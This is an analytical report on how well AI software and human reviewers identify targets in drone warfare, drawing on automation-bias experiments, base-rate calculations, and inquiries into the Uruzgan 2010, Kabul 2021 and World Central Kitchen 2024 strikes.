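Recognising a vehicle that someone has already located is easier, but accuracy depends heavily on the video. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave a general-purpose image model 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine and had it choose a broad category for each, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. It classified 81% of the pictures correctly for the first video, 45% for the second and 88% for the third, and the researchers attribute the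 differences to video quality. An operator who had seen the model do well on the first video would have had no reason to expect it to misclassify more than half the pictures from the second.

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which the same model named 18 types of military vehicle, mostly in clear photographs, with 81% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when wide bars hid about 80% of the image, and by 60 points when simulated rain hid the same share. The bars left some parts of the vehicle intact, whereas the rain broke up every part.

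Extra training does not necessarily solve this. Van Woerden and colleagues trained the final stage of another model on their vehicle photographs, and its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 56% to 88%. But averaged over all levels of simulated snow, its accuracy was about 32%, compared with about 30% without the extra training. A commander who knew only the result for clear pictures would greatly overestimate the benefit in bad weather.

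Software also does worse in places not covered by its training. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a study of search-and-rescue drones, tested a standard detector, YOLO11n, on recordings it had not been trained on. The detector found 54.5% of the people in thermal images, with about one false detection in every seven images. When thresholds set at one mountain location were used at others, colour images produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as intended. The study's own small detector found 33% of people when training and test images came from the same recordings, but 12% when they came from different ones.

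Movement made a large difference too. Venkat and Anjali filmed one person from heights of up to 117 metres and checked whether the person was among the software's 16 most likely finds in each frame. From 117 metres, YOLO11n's finds included the person in up to 92% of frames when the person was walking, but in only 0% to 7.5% when the person stood or lay still in earth-coloured clothes. Both a hiding soldier and a frightened civilian lying on the ground would be hard to find this way.

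Detectors that do well in the laboratory may do worse on a real mission. Venkat and Anjali describe a detector that found 84% of people in a standard set of mountain images. When researchers ran it on 18,759 frames from a search for a missing person, it missed members of the search team, labelled bushes and rocks as people, and produced no useful lead. Another system found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, but it flew about 35 metres up at only one metre per second and combined many thermal images of the same ground.

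The American military's Project Maven, which began using AI to analyse drone video in 2017, had similar problems. According to Lawfare, its early detections were wrong more than half the time. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs a version of the system, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that can "meet or exceed" human detection among the objectives. But even the early software detected someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom all the human screeners had missed. People and software can therefore catch each other's mistakes, as long as the operator examines the picture instead of simply accepting the label.

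## Does human review catch the software's mistakes?

Human review catches many of the software's mistakes if reviewers can check the evidence and judge for themselves, but far fewer if they are unsure and rely on the software. In two experiments with simulated drone strikes, people changed their identification in more than half of the cases where a machine's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random. Army cadets who could check the answer for themselves followed wrong advice much less often.

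### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, which is called an error of commission, as when an operator approves a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a tank. It can also lead a person to miss something because the machine didn't point it out. This is an error of omission, as when an operator overlooks a child because the software drew no box around her.

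In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice in favour of their own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. This is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Teaching operators to distrust the software would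 therefore not solve the problem, because the software is sometimes right that they should hold fire.

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether trust in AI depends on how much a person knows about it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. If drone crews behave in the same way, a short introduction to a targeting system could make them trust it more before they can judge its output well. But the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training.

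### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

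The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinion was random, agreeing with them in half the rounds and disagreeing in the other half.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
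| Went against their first identification on whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In the online experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers, so a robot that disagreed with a correct answer had to be wrong. People who are usually right therefore become less accurate when they give way.

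The robot's agreement also misled participants, raising their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants deferred to a human-like robot 67.9% of the time and to a plain machine 65.1% of the time. The plain machine showed its answer in a text box, which is closer to a label on a drone pilot's screen.

An attentive participant might have become suspicious of the robot, because someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with a faultless robot in only 28% of rounds, not half. But nobody told participants which of their answers were correct, so they had little to judge by. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Pilots may be in a similar position if they never learn who their bombs hit.

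Changing their answers could be reasonable, since participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers and their partner may have seen the picture better. They also couldn't check again because the symbol had gone. That probably made them reverse their answers more often than a pilot with a clear view of a vehicle would, but a pilot looking at a person a few pixels wide has little more to check than they did.

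### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a supposed AI system or human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

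The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which careful participants could find the right answer in the picture. Civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of those trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets when they count only the trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups.

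Even that understates the effect on people who had been right, because wrong advice could not mislead participants whose first answer was already wrong and matched it. Civilians had identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly and cadets 77%. If they did about as well in the test, wrong advice overturned roughly 35% of the civilians' correct answers and 11% of the cadets'. Both are well below the reversal rates of Holbrook's participants. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the answer was visible in the aircraft pictures.

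Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is misleading because it counts everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The AI was correct in only about half the trials, so read literally, the figure would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions. Most of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice presumably agreed with it.

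Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their training, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a little course credit. Once the researchers separated cadets from civilians, people's background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

### What neither experiment tests

Participants in both studies dealt with one picture at a time and had no other tasks. A pilot supervising five bombers has several feeds to watch, and earlier experiments on supervising many vehicles suggest that the pilot will know less about each one. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, far less than a night shift. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

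Real stakes could change the results in either direction. Fear of killing civilians could make a pilot more careful, and Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change their minds after identifying people as civilians. Fear of missing an enemy or holding up an operation could make a pilot less careful.

Neither study measured errors of omission. Both used advice from an unfamiliar source, whereas a pilot may have worked with the same software for months. That experience could teach the pilot where the software fails, but it could also make the pilot complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

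### When half of the flags are wrong

The number of wrong flags a reviewer has to catch depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. On average, the software finds 90% of the targets, or 45, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 objects, or 47.5. Only 45 of its 92.5 flags, or 49%, are right. A manufacturer could still truthfully call this software 95% accurate, because it classifies almost 95% of all the objects correctly.

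If an independent reviewer examines every flag and keeps 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, the approved flags would include 42.75 real targets and 9.5 wrong objects, so 82% would be right. A second reviewer with the same skill might approve half of all flags without examining them. That reviewer would approve about one more real target but 19 more wrong objects, for a total of 28.5 wrong objects, and only 61% of the approvals would be right.

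| Who approves the flags | Real targets approved | Wrong objects approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, software alone | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Independent reviewer | 42.8 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Reviewer who waves through half | 43.9 | 28.5 | 61% |
| Reviewer who judges well, then gives way in 58% of disagreements | 44.1 | 31.7 | 58% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 40.6 | 1.9 | 96% |

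The fourth row uses the reversal rate of Holbrook's students. A reviewer who gave way that often would be less useful than one who skipped half the work. At the 11% reversal rate estimated for the cadets, 76% of approvals would be right.

The same calculation works with odds, which makes it easier to repeat for other numbers:

odds that an approved flag is right = odds that any object is a target × (share of targets passed / share of non-targets passed)

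Each independent check multiplies the odds by another factor of the same kind. Here the odds start at 50 to 950, or 0.053. The software's factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 0.95. The reviewer's factor is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises them to 4.5, a probability of 82%.

If the same software is used over a front line where 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, 95% of its flags are right before anyone reviews them. Over a village where only ten are targets, 15% are right, and the independent reviewer raises that only to 46%, so more than half of the approved strikes would be mistakes. An operator who learned to trust the software at the front could therefore trust it far too much a few kilometres away, even though the software is the same.

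The reviewer in this example sees only what the software flags, so nobody finds the five targets it missed. A missed target is usually less serious than a wrong strike. But if the software also marks people near a target, a civilian it misses can be killed, and checking the marked people more carefully won't prevent that.

### How long does a check take?

One reviewer needs about half an hour to examine 92.5 flags at 20 seconds each, 4.6 hours at three minutes each and more than 15 hours at ten minutes each. A commander who wants all of them checked in an hour must limit each check to about 40 seconds or assign more reviewers.

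The best-known claim about hurried checks comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. Fortune (2024) summarised the report's claims that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate and that its list had at one point held up to 37,000 people, but could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts.

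The Israeli military disputed this in a statement that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, found that vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours. It also reported that at the start of the war the army had lowered the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male, and a soldier described attacks in the Gaza division without any corroboration of Lavender's predictions.

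Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation when they call the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect", but it only partly supports them. The review times it reports, three minutes to five hours, are far longer than 20 seconds, though its accounts of missing checks are, if anything, worse than those in the early reports. The evidence, nearly all from anonymous insiders, suggests that review time varied widely and that some targets got almost no review, but it doesn't establish 20 seconds as the norm.

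If 90% accuracy means that nine out of ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. Checking that a target is a man would remove only the women among them. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on this check without catching many more mistakes, because it doesn't establish whether the man is a militant.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported hurried checks to a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues blame commanders' choices about how much uncertainty to accept. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining analysts won't help much if their orders are to check quickly.

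Strike totals are a poor guide to the time spent on each decision, because many people work on targets at the same time. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force writes that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, or one about every 86 seconds. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli targeting centre around the clock early in the Gaza war. If a third of them were on duty at once, they would have had about 50 minutes of staff time for each target, even at the peak rate of roughly two targets a minute that one historian calculated.

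The effect of time pressure on automation bias is clearer in medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. Wrong advice from the AI overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases. This was no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that other research is mixed, and some studies found less reliance under time pressure.

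### Keeping the reviewer independent

The simplest remedy is to have the operator judge the picture before seeing the software's label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its answer. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a similar approach and cite an experiment in which it helped people plan healthy meals.

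But participants in both target experiments judged first, and many of them still gave way. A first judgement helps only if it limits later changes. One possible rule would let the operator change from "target" to "not a target" at any time, but require new evidence, such as a closer look or a report from the ground, to change from "not a target" to "target". In the base-rate example, this rule would keep the reviewer at 82% instead of 58%, but the reviewer would miss some real targets.

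When software searches a wide scene for people and vehicles, the operator has more difficulty judging an object before seeing the software's label, because the operator has to know where to look. The display could mark a location without a label, but the mark would still suggest that something is there. Also marking objects that the software did not flag would weaken that suggestion.

**Planted false targets** are known non-targets that the system adds to the reviewer's queue as if the software had flagged them. The system records which ones the reviewer approves. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images. The test measures the share of false flags a reviewer lets through, which is the most important unknown in the base-rate example and hard to learn from real strikes. Planted targets could also counter complacency,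 since very accurate software gives a reviewer few mistakes to practise on.

A few planted targets are not enough to test a reviewer. Someone who approves 20% of false flags has an 11% chance of making no errors on ten planted targets. To be 95% sure that a reviewer's error rate is below 5%, a unit would need 59 planted targets and no errors. The system must also prevent weapon release at planted targets, and reviewers must not be able to tell which targets are planted. A reviewer who mistakes a real strike for a test might treat the decision as a formality.

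In the base-rate example, adding **a second reviewer** who works independently raises the share of correct approvals from 82% to 96%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and approves half of the flags without checking them, the share is only 88%. Two people looking at the same blurred image will also tend to make the same mistake, whatever the rules. A second kind of evidence, such as a ground report or another camera angle, may therefore be more useful than a second reviewer. The Israeli army's old requirement of two human sources for a Lavender prediction was a check of this kind.

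A minimum viewing time would rule out the fastest approvals, but it can't make anyone look. With five feeds to watch, a pilot could spend the required 30 seconds watching another aircraft's feed. More time also helps only if there is something to find. Holbrook's participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone. None of the experiments here identifies a number of seconds below which a check becomes worthless, so a fixed minimum would be partly a guess. A unit could set its own minimum by using planted targets to find the approval speed at which errors start to rise.

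**Confidence scores** can direct the reviewer's time to the doubtful cases, but only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the software is right about 80% of the objects it marks as 80% certain. The cadets in Kahn's study responded to a similar signal, a description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had supposedly undergone "extensive testing" and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians made almost no distinction. However, both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the description was no guide to accuracy.

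Calibration can fail when conditions change, for example when software tuned at the front line is used over the village. The person who decides also has to see the score. The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said.

Explanations are a riskier aid because they can increase over-reliance on an AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator can easily check a box drawn around a gun barrel, but a paragraph on why the vehicle is probably military takes time to read and may sound convincing even if it is wrong.

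The design of the display can also affect how many mistakes operators correct. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took more effort. If an operator can approve a target with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, they may let more of the software's mistakes through, and people could be killed as a result.

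### Are people and software better together?

Supporters of AI in targeting can reply that it should be compared with people working alone, who also make mistakes. The base-rate example supports them. If the independent reviewer had to examine all 1,000 objects without software and made the same kinds of error, they would approve 47.5 real targets and 190 wrong objects, so only 20% of the approvals would be right, compared with 49% for the software alone and 82% for both together. The combination does better because the two make different mistakes, so its advantage shrinks as the reviewer starts to copy the software.

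The expert pathologists in Rosbach's experiment did better overall with the AI than without it, though it misled them in some cases. It reduced the effect of time pressure, and pathologists with more professional experience relied on it less. The cadets' results also suggest that the people who will use such systems can do better than the public. The Israeli military says its tools have made its targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

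Evidence from actual strikes is less encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, published by the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that the AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time. The software has also improved a great deal since then.

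The number of strikes may matter more than the accuracy of each. If a unit carries out 100 strikes and 20% are mistakes, it hits 20 wrong targets. If software and careful review cut the error rate to 10% but the unit now carries out 300 strikes, it hits 30. The increase can be much larger than threefold. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the AI system generated 100 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that such systems mainly serve to produce as many potential targets as possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the systems used against Iran largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

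## What has gone wrong when crews confirmed targets by video?

Crews have killed civilians after watching them on video for hours, because they decided early that the target was hostile and then took ordinary behaviour as proof. Official inquiries examined three such strikes, in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021 and in Gaza in 2024. In at least two of them, someone on the attacking side had information before the strike suggesting that the target was not hostile. In all three, a team was watching one convoy or one car, so the mistakes were not caused by one person watching too many screens.

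### A convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, expecting a Taliban attack. Three vehicles were driving through the hills a few kilometres away, and American helicopters attacked them. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, describes the passengers as men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, and families on their way to relatives or medical appointments. The official account, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured among more than 30 civilians.

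A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the convoy for three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) gives a total of more than four hours, counting surveillance by a gunship crew overhead and by video analysts in Florida, known as screeners. Officers at command posts in Kandahar and Bagram also had the Predator's video on their screens. The ground commander in Khod, who decided on the attack, could not see the vehicles, and neither could the helicopter crews until they arrived.

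Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute from the file of Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry. At 05:36 the screeners reported a child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The Predator's sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles, and told the air controller with the ground commander about two "possible" children. Soon afterwards the screeners described a man helping a child into a vehicle. The crew saw a scuffle, and the pilot reported a potential use of human shields.

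About two hours later, the screeners counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children, then changed the two possible children to one adolescent. They had been right about the children but had missed the women in the convoy, so even the most careful watchers had an incomplete view of who was there.

The convoy's direction should have been easier to judge. It was about 5.5 km from Khod when the aircraft first spotted it and about 15 km away when the helicopters attacked. At 07:10 a screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles were too far away to be circling round to attack the troops from the side. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that two passing jets had spooked the convoy, and the pilot never passed the screener's view to the ground force. He later told McHale that assuming an attack was the conservative choice because it protected American soldiers. That reasoning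 leaves out the harm of killing the wrong people. The ground commander had other reasons for alarm, since intercepted radio messages described insurgents gathering.

The description of the convoy also grew more threatening as people passed it on. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews heard that troops were already in a fight and took off expecting trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

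Shortly after 08:00 a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, came into the command post at Kandahar, read the messages, watched the video and advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. The staff decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them, but nobody told the ground commander. He said he reported his own plan to attack between 08:20 and 08:30, but McHale's team could not check this because its transcripts of his reports stopped at 06:50. The attacking helicopters fired until a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children.

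McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that they had ignored or played down anything that did not support an attack. He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse what they were seeing. He recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it led people to treat every man as a fighter.

### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American troops there, and intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, described what followed in a briefing that CENTCOM published as *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). Up to six Reaper drones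 were watching a compound linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there at 08:52. The strike cell, the team running the operation, had the car followed for the next eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the car spent several hours that day at the group's office. Late in the afternoon it dropped off its passengers one by one. This fits the end of a working day at least as well as the start of an attack. At 16:51 the car backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport. The strike cell feared the car could reach the airport within moments and wanted to hit it while it was parked. A missile struck at 16:53. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), it killed three men and seven children.

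Before the Kabul airstrike, the strike cell had watched the car for eight hours, but it had only about two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard. It reported two men. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child, whom nobody noticed at the time. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* notes that parts of the footage are hard to make out even for a viewer under no pressure.

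Still, people found evidence of civilian casualties quickly once they looked for it. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that one witness heard about possible civilian casualties some 20 minutes after the strike, and that within three hours analysts believed three children had died.

McKenzie said this was "not a rushed strike" and, later in the same briefing, spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the watchers had hours to compare the car with their intelligence reports but no time to learn who lived at the house.

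Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. Teams outside the strike cell could add context only by typing in a chat, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". His full report is classified, so outsiders can't see who raised doubts or how far those doubts were passed on.

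### An aid convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024 the Israeli army killed seven people delivering food for the charity World Central Kitchen. One of them was Australian, and Australia asked Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. His findings are in DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). He had no power to demand evidence, but the army showed him 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

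Two drones followed the convoy to a warehouse. On the way, a locally hired guard on top of a truck fired into the air, and a major at the brigade in charge of the area judged that Hamas was hijacking the aid. At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people, two to four of them armed, moved around the charity's cars. The brigade asked permission to attack the cars. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close, and the division commander prohibited further strikes around aid convoys that night. As people got into the cars, a drone operator reported that one of the drivers had put a gun inside. Military officials later said it was a bag (Michigan Public, 2024).

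The charity's three cars then drove west, and the guards' car drove north, followed by one of the drones. After about three minutes, the drone filmed up to four gunmen getting out and entering another building. The brigade gave up on attacking them because there was too little time before they went inside. It had seen two to four gunmen at the warehouse and now had up to four on video somewhere else, so it should have asked who was left in the charity's cars. But the brigade's staff decided that those cars had become legitimate targets once they left the warehouse.

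Other information could have stopped the attack. The charity had given the Israeli authorities a plan that listed its vehicles, people and route, but those details never reached the brigade or the drone operators. The cars had the charity's logos on their roofs, but the drones' cameras could not show them at night. The Israeli office that coordinates aid was trying to contact the charity about the armed men, and these exchanges seem to have continued after the cars had been hit.

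The three strikes came about two minutes apart. The first probably killed one person, and the two survivors moved to the next car. After the second strike, two survivors moved to the last car. The brigade broke the army's own rules by not identifying its target again before the second and third strikes, which killed the other six people.

The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) blamed a mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and an attack that broke the army's procedures. The head of the army's inquiry told Binskin that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas from the drone video alone. Binskin also blamed the missing plan, the lack of a direct line to the aid workers and, probably, confirmation bias. The army's public statement did not mention that the guards' car drove north, although this was probably the clearest sign on the video that the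 brigade was attacking the wrong people.

### Ordinary events read as evidence

In all three cases, the people watching the video saw real events but misinterpreted them. The table gives examples from Gregory's reconstruction, McKenzie's briefing and Binskin's report. Truthout reported that the containers in Kabul held water.

| Strike | What the video showed | What the watchers inferred | More likely explanation |
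|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | People stopping to pray at dawn | They were Taliban | Devout Muslims pray at dawn |
| Uruzgan | No weapons when people got out | The weapons were still in the vehicles | There were few weapons, or none |
| Uruzgan | Vehicles turning west | They were flanking the troops | They were travelling on |
| Kabul | A man handing over a bag | Preparation for an attack like the one three days earlier | An ordinary bag |
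| Kabul | Men loading containers | Explosives | Water |
| Kabul | A large fireball after the missile hit | The car had carried explosives | A propane tank behind the car |
| Gaza | A driver putting something in a car | A gun | A bag |

The odds calculation for software flags also works for clues like these. Each clue should multiply the odds that a person is an attacker by how much more often attackers show it than innocent people do. A dawn prayer in rural Afghanistan should barely change them, because nearly everybody there prays.

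Suppose a watcher starts with a 1% chance that a car carries a bomb and then sees ten harmless events, none of which should change that figure. If the watcher wrongly treats each event as twice as likely when the car carries a bomb, the odds double each time and end up 1,024 times higher. The estimated chance rises to 2% after one event and 91% after ten. Nobody in Kabul calculated like this, but the example shows how prolonged observation can turn a small, repeated misjudgement into high confidence.

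Watching for longer helps if the crew sees behavior that would be unlikely from an attacker and treats it as evidence against an attack. In Uruzgan, the convoy drove away from the troops for more than an hour, but the crew explained this by supposing that it would turn back.

### Why more watchers did not prevent the mistakes

Extra watchers help most when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that something they all share, such as an obscured view or the same briefing, makes everyone miss a child 30% of the time, and that the rest of the time each person has an independent 50% chance of missing the child. One watcher then misses the child 65% of the time, two watchers 48%, and five watchers 32%. Adding more people can't bring the figure below 30%. The numbers are invented, but the courtyard in Kabul fits the pattern, since several people had access to the video and all missed the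 child.

The screeners in Uruzgan saw the children, but the information had to pass through the intelligence coordinator, the pilot and the air controller to reach the ground commander. If people pass a doubt on intact 80% of the time at each of these four handoffs, it reaches the commander intact only 41% of the time. Adding analysts at the start of the chain would not improve those odds much.

Similar failures occurred in other strikes. In April 2011 a drone killed American troops in Helmand province, Afghanistan, in an operation that involved people at four sites, including a Marine base in Helmand and an analyst's post in Indiana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. A U.S. military inquiry (2018) into an April 2018 strike in Somalia found that nobody had passed on a disagreement about how many people were in the target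 vehicle.

Said recommended adding a red team to the strike cell, meaning someone whose job is to question its conclusions. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes his example of a person who points out that the same behaviour could be nefarious or "very benign". The idea is sensible, but the screeners in Uruzgan already did something like this, and the crew could disregard them. A red team probably needs to be able to speak directly to the person with release authority, and to delay a strike until somebody has answered its question.

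Bringing in someone new can also help, but not always. Captain Cowan had not spent the night following the convoy, and he saw no sign of hostile intent after a short look. Colonel Gus Benton, a commander at Bagram, also came to the video late. According to his own testimony, he walked in and asked "Have we dropped?" He then pressed for a strike because he thought the convoy was approaching Khod. He had not looked at a map and had missed a marker on the screen that showed the convoy's direction. Both men saw the same video, and the main difference was that Cowan was asking whether a strike was justified.

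### What would change with several aircraft per operator

Controlling many bombers at once would make it harder for a pilot to watch a target continuously. A pilot who connected to a bomber only for the last few minutes would not have seen the convoy in Uruzgan turn away or the gunmen in Gaza leave in another car. That pilot would depend on a summary, which can omit or weaken reasons to doubt the target. In Uruzgan, the pilot's summary changed "two children" to "two possible children" within minutes.

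A pilot who arrives late has the advantage of not having been persuaded by hours of watching. In Uruzgan, a member of the special forces team recalled that the impression of an approaching enemy "kept on building, and building, and building". An army could use this advantage by showing the pilot the video and the location before the conclusion, just as an operator can judge a picture before seeing the software's label. The advantage is lost if the pilot receives only a message that reconnaissance has confirmed a command post.

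A pilot supervising several bombers would also have less time to question each identification. The strike cell in Kabul had about two minutes to check the courtyard, and a pilot who divided that time equally among five aircraft would have had 24 seconds for each. A queue of bombers also encourages the mistake that caused most of the deaths in the Gaza case, carrying an identification over from one target to the next. If three vehicles are travelling together and a bomber is waiting for each, the pilot can save several minutes of checking by treating them as one target.

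Several aircraft could reduce urgency, though, if they let a commander follow a target and decide later. In Gaza, the brigade had little time because the gunmen were about to enter a building. In Kandahar, an officer worried that the convoy might reach a compound where the rules would make a strike harder. In both cases, a second or third drone to keep watching might have made waiting easier. Cheap aircraft help because a commander can afford to replace one that runs low on battery. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the gunship had to leave when its fuel ran low, and its crew thought the troops would be in greater danger without it.

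More aircraft would have helped less in Kabul, because the urgency there came from fear of another bombing and up to six Reapers were available that morning. Commanders may also use spare aircraft to attack more targets instead of watching each one for longer.

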